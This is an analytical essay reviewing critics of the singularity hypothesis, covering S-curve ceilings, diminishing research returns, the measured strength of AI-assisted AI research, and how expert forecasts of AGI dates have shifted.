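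Modis calculates that when a process following an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, a gap he thinks most people could notice. From the history of American oil production, transistor counts and world population, he estimates that a growth process starts to seriously affect society between 7% and 13% of its ceiling. If so, anything already changing society can grow to at most fourteen times its current level, which he considers too little to be alarming.

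Three examples are weak evidence for where computing stands on its curve. An S-curve and an exponential barely differ early on. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is about 1%, so a technology that could still grow a hundredfold would look the same as one with no limit. For one population series that covers only the start of a curve, Modis puts the uncertainty in the ceiling at up to 75% either way. He has also mistaken a slowdown for a ceiling. From early-2000s data, he concluded that internet use in the United States had levelled off at about 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini give the recent figure as about 92% and still rising.

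In his reply, printed after Modis's chapter, Kurzweil uses computing to illustrate his idea that one S-curve follows another. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits then replaced separate transistors. He says that calculations per second per dollar grew at least exponentially through these changes for over a century. Modis had already argued that a series of small S-curves adds up to a large one, which also levels off. Kurzweil dismissed this point as irrelevant, but he accepts an ultimate limit, set by the matter and energy that computing requires. He puts that limit trillions of times above the level at the time.

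Fisher and Severini summarize Kurzweil's reply to Modis as a disagreement only about when the curves level off. The printed reply is less friendly than that. Kurzweil accuses Modis of attacking a straw man and of bringing in data on car accidents and AIDS that have nothing to do with information technology. Still, both men accept a ceiling, and the summary fairly describes what they still dispute.

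The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis over when growth will level off can also be a dispute about whether an intelligence explosion will happen at all, because on a curve that doubles every two years, levelling off later also means levelling off higher. Modis's ceiling, a fourteenfold increase, is nearly four doublings away, or about eight years of growth. Kurzweil's, a trillionfold increase, is forty doublings away, or eighty years. Suppose an intelligence explosion requires computing a million times cheaper than today's, which is twenty doublings away. It could begin in about forty years under Kurzweil's ceiling, but never under Modis's. They disagree only about the date if the required level is below both ceilings, and nobody knows where that level is. Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, asked the more useful question of what level of computing and software is enough, and whether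 progress will get there.

Modis claims less than his title suggests. He argues against a singularity in the twenty-first century and regards longer forecasts as closer to science fiction, though he extends his reassurance about superhuman machines to 2700. He also allows that a new series of S-curves may begin around 2030. His argument supports a low probability of arrival by 2100 but is much less informative about later centuries.

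Modis's second argument uses the dates of great milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumes that all of them are equally important and defines importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means a bigger change. If the change per milestone grows exponentially, the gaps shrink towards zero and change runs away. This exponential version of his model predicted milestones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change by about 2023. The S-curve version put the next milestone in 2033 and the following one in 2078. Two decades after his first forecast, Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, pointed out that the first three dates had passed without a milestone and took this to confirm that there will be no singularity. The missed dates count against a runaway on that timetable, but they are little evidence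 against Kurzweil's date of 2045, because Modis had conceded that his method could easily be wrong by more than twenty years.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, has since added AI to the list as the latest milestone, comparable in importance to the internet. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, expects the next one around 2050 and concludes that change is near its peak. The 2023 date is ten years earlier than the milestone he had forecast for 2033, but the new list covers only human history, so the two are not strictly comparable. The last four gaps between milestones in the new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. None is longer than the one before it, so the slowdown he describes lies almost entirely in the part of his curve that extends beyond the data. He has also suggested that people's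 better memory of recent events could by itself make milestones seem to crowd together, which would undermine both sides' arguments.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues more directly against runaway improvement. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), he observes that most AI systems improve quickly at first and then with increasing difficulty. If a system starts at 1, gains 0.5 in its first round of self-improvement, and then gains half as much in each round as in the one before, it can improve forever without reaching 2.

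The example shows that endless self-improvement need not produce anything remarkable, but not that gains will shrink that fast. If the gains were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would also shrink every time, yet the total would eventually pass any level. Reaching ten times the starting level would take more than 12,000 rounds, so whether this counts as a runaway depends on how long a round takes.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) collects evidence on how fast research gains shrink in practice. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to double the number of transistors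 on a chip rose eighteenfold. Thorstad expects machine researchers to meet the same difficulty because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

Thorstad uses the chip figures against Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* models an explosion in which a = 2. Bostrom assumes that research effort rises in proportion to machine intelligence, while the difficulty of each further gain falls in proportion to it. In his model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom supports the assumption of falling difficulty with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, which he attributes to roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, and that difficulty therefore rose.

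Thorstad is right that the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, but his conclusion depends on the unit of progress. Bostrom defined difficulty as the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, not for a doubling. After 43 years of doubling every two years, a chip has about 3 million times as many transistors, so the next doubling adds about 3 million times as many as the first did. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

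The same figures give a rough value for a. The yearly percentage gain is research effort multiplied by research productivity, and productivity fell eighteenfold while transistor counts rose 3 million-fold. That is close to what would happen if productivity were proportional to I^(−0.2), with I standing for the transistor count. If machines took over the research and their total effort grew as I^k, then:

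dI/dt = c × I × I^k × I^(−0.2) = c × I^(0.8 + k)

If their effort kept pace with transistor counts, k would be 1 and a would be 1.8, so growth would run away even though ideas were getting harder to find at the historical rate. If k were only 0.1, a would be 0.9 and growth would slow. The turning point is k = 0.2. This is one industry's history, and it may not apply to software or to the next forty years of chip research. Still, to argue that growth will slow, critics have to show both that ideas are getting harder to find and that better machines add little to the research effort.

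Thorstad also argues that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

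One difficulty with this argument, which Walsh mentions in passing, is that exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points gives a player odds of ten to one, and 800 points a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Someone could call the same record slow or explosive. The measure that matters for an intelligence explosion is how much useful AI research a machine can do, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

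### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even if most of the research speeds up, the rest may limit overall progress. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be made faster and the remaining tenth cannot. The algorithm can never run more than ten times faster, however fast the nine-tenths becomes. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

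This is a good argument against an explosion that takes days. It is weaker against one that takes decades, because a tenfold increase in speed would still pack ten years of research into one, and because the slow tenth may itself get faster with time. A bottleneck limits the pace of progress and leaves the final level open. It therefore bears on the date of very capable machines, and on how abrupt their arrival would be, more than on whether they arrive. (Economists apply the same reasoning to the wider economy after powerful AI exists, which is a dispute about effects.)

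Physical limits restrict the level that progress can reach. Thorstad points out that chips are running into problems with heat, that new factories cost billions of dollars, and that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are limits on one way of building computers, and Kurzweil would expect another to replace it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't require more energy than physics allows.

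Walsh is more careful about the limits. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum, and little reason to think that the maximum is far above it. He also notes that some problems grow harder so quickly that even exponentially faster computers cannot keep up, and that no computer of the ordinary kind can solve undecidable problems. That is true, but human engineers face the same problems and design computers anyway. As Walsh says, much of AI consists of shortcuts that work in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He adds that shortcuts have limits too, but nobody has shown that designing a better machine runs into them.

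### Being clever and becoming cleverer

Walsh argues that people who predict a singularity confuse doing a task well with improving one's own ability to do it, and he considers this one of his best arguments. People learn chess or Spanish far more easily than they get better at learning. When he wrote, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had made programs much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. Researchers had made every improvement to the method.

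He objects that speed alone is not enough, because a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. He also sees no reason why passing human intelligence should set off runaway progress, since it is one point on a long range that starts with the cockroach.

The dog example is persuasive only for minds that lack the relevant ability. A chess player who thinks a hundred times faster gains a great deal because she can already play, and a machine that can already do AI research would gain in the same way. Good's argument also gives a reason to treat one point on the range of intelligence as special, the point at which a machine can do the work of its designers. Walsh replies, correctly, that this assumes people are clever enough to build such a machine and that the machine would be clever enough to start the process. But his own forecast grants part of this, since he expected machines to surpass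 people in 30 or 40 years, between about 2046 and 2056.

So Walsh predicts superhuman machines but denies the singularity. He thinks people may have to program much of the progress "painfully" themselves, and that the effects on society may be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists expect. A pollster would count him as a sceptic after asking about the singularity, but as a believer after asking whether machines will be more intelligent than people by 2060.

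Thorstad commits himself to less, granting for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence but making no forecast that they will go further. He accepts that research may still go a short way beyond present knowledge even if ideas become harder to find. But he rejects the claim that rapid growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Without calling it impossible, he says this is an extraordinary claim that its defenders have not supported, and that it deserves low confidence until they do.

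Everything in his paper is compatible with machines moderately more capable than people. Whether machines *far* more capable would arrive later or never depends on whether progress continues slowly or stops a little above the human level. Neither he nor Walsh establishes which will happen.

### Whether AI research now feeds on itself

Walsh's observation that AI does nothing to improve AI was accurate in 2016 but now needs qualification. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how coding changed at the company. People wrote the code until 2023, when they began using chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. According to Anthropic figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI), Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview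 release of its coding tool, and code output per person has risen eightfold.

OpenAI has published something similar, a chart of how much the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents costs per day, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced (Willison, 2026). The cost was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the final jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

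These figures show that AI companies use AI heavily in their own research, but not how much faster the research goes as a result. Writing eight times as much code doesn't make progress eight times as fast if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Both sets of figures also come from companies that sell coding agents. Faster progress wouldn't by itself prove that the feedback is strong, because spending has also grown quickly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate it grows about a hundredfold in four years, which would improve the models even if AI systems wrote none of the code.

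Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the strength of the feedback. They break it into links and give each an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. As an invented example, suppose a 1% better model makes researchers 0.5% more productive, and 1% more productive researchers make the next model 0.6% better. The product is 0.3, so an initial gain of 1% leads to a further gain of 0.3%, then 0.09%, and so on, adding about 0.43% in total. If the product were greater than 1, each further gain would be larger than the last.

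Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. In the equation at the start of this section, a would be below 1 and rising. That makes forecasting harder still, because the equation treats a as fixed, and past growth can't be used to predict when a will pass 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might become much better at the tests that AI researchers use without becoming much better at other valuable work. Progress could then accelerate rapidly inside the laboratories while the world outside changed only modestly. Someone who expects this accepts much of Good's mechanism but disputes how severe its effects would be.

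Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's authors, explain how far they trust its result in a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. They call their estimates very loose and a first draft. They are least sure of the central link, from more capable models to faster improvement in algorithms. They say an acceleration could fade because data, experiments, or computing power for training or running models run short, or because the gains apply only to particular algorithms or only to research. Thorstad lists much the same obstacles, but Cunningham and Whitfill draw a different conclusion. They do not find the evidence for any of the obstacles overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

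Thorstad and METR differ partly over the burden of proof, and a reader could agree with both. Thorstad asks whether anyone has given good reasons to believe in a runaway. METR's job is to assess risk, so an outcome that nobody can rule out matters to it even if it is unlikely.

Cunningham and Whitfill also warn that people use "recursive self-improvement" in incompatible ways. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which plainly exists. Others mean feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or research with no people involved. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

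The speed of progress also depends on how long each turn of the loop takes, as well as on how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this time as the delay between an improvement in AI and the more productive research that results, alongside the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further improvements get harder. If each turn had to wait for a new chip factory, even strong feedback might take decades to make machines far more capable than people.

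Both Walsh and someone who expects a runaway in the 2030s would predict weak feedback in 2026, so it does little to decide between them. The apparent strengthening is more awkward for Walsh, since his argument gives no reason to expect it. It would help to know how much faster a laboratory improves its algorithms when it gets a better model but no additional chips or staff. Cunningham and Whitfill say the companies could release more of the relevant data, and their paper lists what they would like to see.

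## Critics who say it is far off

Some of the best-known sceptics accept that machines will probably match people one day, and dispute only the dates others give. Their own estimates range from about 2035 to 2300, so "far off" can mean anything from ten years to nearly three centuries.

### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote a well-known reply to Kurzweil. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it would be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by a research group that collects AI forecasts, treats the article as a claim about 2045, Kurzweil's date. The argument runs roughly as follows:

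1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely by 2045.
4. Therefore human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves argued mainly that the brain is hard to understand. Each discovery about it exposes further complexity, they held, which slows the next discovery, so only a massive acceleration of neuroscience could meet Kurzweil's timetable. This may be true, but engineers have since made most of their progress by building systems from scratch. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, owe little to detailed brain science, yet they hold conversations and write software that no program could have managed in 2011. They may still fall short of human level in 2045, but the pace of progress no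 longer depends on neuroscience.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than Allen thought, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. But a short specification can be very hard to find, and a genome produces an intelligent adult only with the help of a living cell and years of experience. The size of the genome is therefore weak evidence about the date. Both sides accepted that the singularity could arrive.

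### From "not by this method" to "not soon"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives some of the most distant dates. Brooks (2017) wrote that human-level AI is "of course" possible in principle, but that perhaps "we humans are just not smart enough" to work out how to build it. The second remark leaves open the possibility that it will never arrive.

When the writer Martin Ford asked 18 AI experts when AGI would arrive, the average answer was about 2099. Brooks said 2200, and in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) he wished he had said 2300. In 2025 he told an interviewer that AGI "could be 300 years away" because researchers may be working with "the wrong kind of stuff" (Meriwether-Hocker, 2025, *iRobot Founder*). He compared them to Isaac Newton, who could never have made gold by alchemy because turning one element into another is a nuclear process and nobody in his day knew that atoms have a nucleus.

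In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares present AI methods to aircraft. He expects them to have effects as large as those aircraft had on war, trade and travel. But he compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no aircraft can reach, however much it is improved. Human-level AI would need a new invention, as reaching the Moon needed the rocket. Nobody knows how hard that invention will be. In the analogy, the planet's size is unknown, and on a much larger planet with stronger gravity, even chemical rockets might not reach orbit.

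His reasoning goes from the method to the date in four steps:

1. Present methods will never reach human-level intelligence.
2. So somebody must invent a different method.
3. Inventing and developing it will take a very long time.
4. Therefore human-level intelligence is far off.

The conclusion about the date depends entirely on the third step, and the analogy gives that step little support. Not knowing the right method means the date could be either earlier or later than expected. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his equation for rocket flight in 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and people walked on the Moon 66 years later.

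Brooks's own forecasting record includes an example of faster change. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the main idea. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, identifies it as LLMs, which took over in 2023 and are based on a paper from June 2017. At the same six-year pace, a replacement for LLMs could already be in print and could be in wide use in the early 2030s. Brooks expects several candidates but no clear winner by 2036. That is a reasonable guess, but it covers only one decade, far less than 300 years.

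He has also used driverless cars to argue that AGI is far off. A machine with human-level intelligence could surely drive, so AGI must take at least as long as full self-driving, and Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to join the roads over 30 to 50 years. But Urmson was describing the spread of the technology after its invention, which is usually much slower than the first success. Also, many definitions of AGI cover only mental work, so a system could meet them without being able to drive.

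Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, accepts Brooks's first step but not his third. In September 2026 he called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Yet he has long said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. He left Meta to found a company that develops an alternative to LLMs, based on systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

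Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also objects to the method. He thinks neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In September 2026, he disputed a claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already AGI, but he doesn't think AGI is impossible. In 2022, he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that it would not arrive by the end of 2029. Marcus said he would concede if machines could do three of five tasks, one of which was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk did not take the bet.

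Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, gave a much earlier date than Brooks. In October 2025 he put AGI about a decade away because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, still had so many faults to fix. "They just don't work," he said. Within three months he had changed his mind about the agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reports that he credited new models but insisted that agents still need human direction and judgement.

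In the autumn of 2026, Karpathy wrote that most professionals saw only modest gains, while a few felt "the vertigo of the curve going vertical" (quoted in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents that can tackle years*). None of these remarks includes a new date for AGI. But he had based his ten-year estimate on how much work agents still needed, so their improvement is a reason to shorten it.

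### The 2016 survey and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had caused needless alarm, and he set out to learn what experts believed. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

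| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September, Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review*. The headline was that the experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The last two rows together make up 92.5% of the answers.

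Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had no question about threats. It asked for a date, and a distant date does not mean the risk is small. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", yet he was among the best-known people warning of the danger. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough, and he thought expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

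Bostrom had asked about harm in an earlier survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 replied, so the survey is weak evidence of what the whole field believed, but it does address the question in Etzioni's headline. Dafoe and Russell also compared the dates given in the two surveys in more detail. FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, summarised their finding by saying that the two surveys had similar results.

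Dafoe and Russell overreached when they claimed that the same answers would have supported a headline saying that three-quarters of experts regard superintelligence as inevitable. A fellow who thought superintelligence only 60% likely to arrive eventually could have ticked "in more than 25 years" without regarding it as inevitable. Etzioni made a disagreement about whether superintelligence will arrive look like agreement about safety by grouping the 20 fellows who answered "never" with the 54 who answered "in more than 25 years". If the 20 are right, superintelligence will never pose a risk, whereas a later arrival only postpones the risk.

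Etzioni overlooked a position that was already in print, that human-level machines are far off but still a serious worry. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) includes a statement by writers who expected such machines later than most AI scientists did. They still wanted research to begin, because they thought making the machines safe would take several decades. If the machines are 50 years away and the safety work takes 40, the work has to start within ten years.

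Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed with his critics that personal attacks have no place in the debate, that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences, but did not address the argument about distant dates.

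Brooks has offered a better defence of Etzioni's position. He argued in 2019 that if AGI is far off, people can say nothing sensible today about its promises or threats, because it will arrive in a world they cannot predict. This would justify declining to estimate the probability of a severe outcome, but not calling it low, so it would not support Etzioni's headline either.

### How forecasts hide "never"

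Etzioni's survey let people answer "never", but many forecasts require a year, which someone who expects no such event can't give. One solution is to ask people how likely the event is before some late date, and then when they expect it if it does happen. The year can still mislead if a headline reports it without that probability.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen. The median probability was 80%. Assuming they do agree before 2100, the median year was 2050.

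Suppose that one person holds both views. Let p be her probability that AGI arrives before 2100, and let G(t) be her probability that it arrives by year t, given that it arrives before 2100. Then her overall probability of arrival by year t is:

F(t) = p × G(t)

For 2050, F is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so she thinks it more likely than not that there will be no AGI by then. Her unconditional median is the year in which F reaches 50%. That happens when G reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, at some point after 2050 that depends on the shape of G. If she spreads the second half of G evenly from 2050 to 2100, G rises by one percentage point a year and reaches 62.5% in 2062.

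The next table keeps the conditional median at 2050, with the same even spread, and changes only p.

| Chance of arrival before 2100 | Value of G at the unconditional median | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2062 |
| 60% | 83.3% | 2083 |
| 50% | 100% | 2100 |
| 40% | none | not before 2100 |

All five people would truthfully answer "2050" when asked when AGI will arrive if it arrives this century, though the last one thinks it probably won't. The probability that it won't arrive this century also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of sceptic. Brooks, whose date is 2300, and someone who says "never" would both put the chance of AGI before 2100 near zero.

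This calculation works for one person but only roughly for a group, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people. In an invented panel of three, one person gives a 95% chance and a conditional median of 2035, another gives 80% and 2070, and the third gives 40% and 2050. The group medians are 80% and 2050, which suggests a date in the early 2060s. But the individual unconditional medians are shortly after 2035, some time after 2070, and not before 2100, so the middle one is later than 2070. Without the individual answers, there is no way to tell in which direction a real panel differs from the rough calculation.

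### How the dates have moved

Forecasters also define the event differently, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Event | Median or expected year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, survey of AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 (in 2022), 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI Impacts, survey of AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2164 (in 2022), 2116 (in 2023) |
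| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests | 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | 2032 (July 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 (spring 2026) |
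| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | Full automation | 2040 (November 2026) |

The two AI Impacts rows come from the same surveys. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the median dates for the two in the 2023 survey were 69 years apart. The "every task" date moved by only 13 years during the year in which ChatGPT became famous. The wording of the question therefore affected the forecasts more than that year's news did, so a forecast is best compared with earlier answers to the same question.

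Most forecast dates have moved earlier. As recently as 2021, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, put the first general AI system well past 2040. But the shift has not been steady. In April 2025, Kokotajlo co-wrote a scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Later that year he pushed his own estimate out to about 2030, and by November 2026 he had returned to 2027.

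In a conversation published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed an intelligence explosion that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of this before 2029 above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil is the more sceptical of the two, but nearly all of Etzioni's fellows would have thought a one in five chance within about two years far too high. Patel found that the two agreed on much more than he had expected.

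Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd’s own forecasts were also too slow, although he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. These results are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts for the next year or two. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because progress could be fast on everything the forecasters predicted and still stall on an ability that none of them measured.

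### What waiting can settle

People who agree on a definition of AGI can check the prediction "There will be no AGI before 2040" on 1 January 2040, or earlier if AGI arrives and proves it false. AGI's arrival would also refute the claim "There will never be AGI", but waiting could not prove that claim, because AGI might still arrive later.

Waiting without AGI arriving provides some evidence for "never". Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a conditional median of 2050, has placed 40% on before 2050, 40% on between 2050 and 2100, and 20% on after 2100 or never. If 2050 passes without AGI, her chance of arrival before 2100 falls from 80% to 40/60, or 67%. A forecast of 2300 has a deadline, but nobody alive today is likely to see it, so in practice it is almost as hard to refute as "never".

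Brooks has risked being proved wrong on more than his date for AGI. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, which he promised to score every year until 2050. He has left the original wording unchanged. He predicted no AI system with the ongoing existence of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He marked a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday, rather than never.

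Brooks has a good record on robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared two of his predictions correct 18 months early. He had said that no robot would give elderly people general physical help, or carry parcels from a van into a house, before 2028, and he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. His wrong predictions were often too optimistic, as he now admits of his expectation that a conversational agent with long-term memory of its context would be in use by 2025. But many of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date. Delays can never refute such predictions, so the list favours a pessimist in slow-moving fields.

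His treatment of driverless taxis is more questionable. He predicted that no such service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point in a major American city before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, appears to offer one already. Brooks replies that its cars are not truly driverless because remote staff step in when they get confused, and he has a scoring category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases. Yet he counts Waymo's cars as driverless when he scores his prediction that 50 large cities would not have such taxis before 2028. This is to his credit, since it makes the 50-city prediction easier to refute, but by the same standard his 2032 prediction would already have failed.

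Brooks has been less careful with his reasons for thinking the singularity distant. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Coding agents have since proved that wrong, and Brooks now credits them with real progress in a "narrow" field. He may have other good reasons for a late date, such as the slow progress of robots. But he cited programs' poor understanding of code as evidence that machines were far from improving themselves, so now that they understand it better, he should move his date at least somewhat closer.

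The same test applies to someone who moves from "never" to "later". She is updating honestly if she says which of her reasons has failed and what she now expects, as Karpathy did when he changed his mind about agents. If she keeps redefining the event so that nothing counts, or gives no date for "later", she is evading the question.

An honest update can also be small. Suppose that in 2015 a critic gave AGI a 5% chance of ever arriving, and that she has since seen progress four times as likely if AGI is coming as if it never will. Her odds rise from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, or about 17%. She would still be right to say "probably never", but she could no longer dismiss the question of when AGI might arrive, and she should be able to name something that would raise her estimate again by 2030.

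## Critics who expect powerful AI and dispute its effects

Some sceptics expect machines to become very capable, possibly soon, but doubt that the result will amount to a singularity. They dispute its severity, which covers four questions that people tend to answer together: how large the change will be, how fast it will come, whether it will be good or bad, and whether people will stay in control.

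The size of a change is easy to confuse with its speed. A tenfold rise in output per person is very large, but spread over a century it requires growth of about 2.3% a year, only a little above the long-run American rate. Reaching it in ten years would require about 26% a year, which no large country has ever sustained. AI could also do harm while people remain in control of it, for example if a government used obedient machines to oppress its citizens.

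The physicist Chaisson expects superintelligence but denies that it would be a break with the past. He disputes only the size of the change, which he judges only against the whole history of the cosmos. His view is compatible with a change that comes quickly and goes badly for people. The critics who call AI "normal" make a much stronger claim, because they compare it with electricity and the internet.

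### Four stages with separate speed limits

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They separate invention (new methods), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion (their spread through firms and institutions). In a talk for the World Bank with the same title, Narayanan split diffusion into two stages and listed what slows each of the four resulting stages.

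| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

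The gap between the first two stages explains why test scores mislead. A model that passes the bar exam may still be unable to do a lawyer's daily work, which is different from answering exam questions. Unreliability also widens the gap. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

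Narayanan cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. They used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which raised productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures imply that people produced about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it. Better models could increase that hourly gain, but the overall gain was small mainly because people used AI for so few hours.

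Adaptation is slower still. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had rearranged their buildings and work around it. Some institutions never make such changes. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

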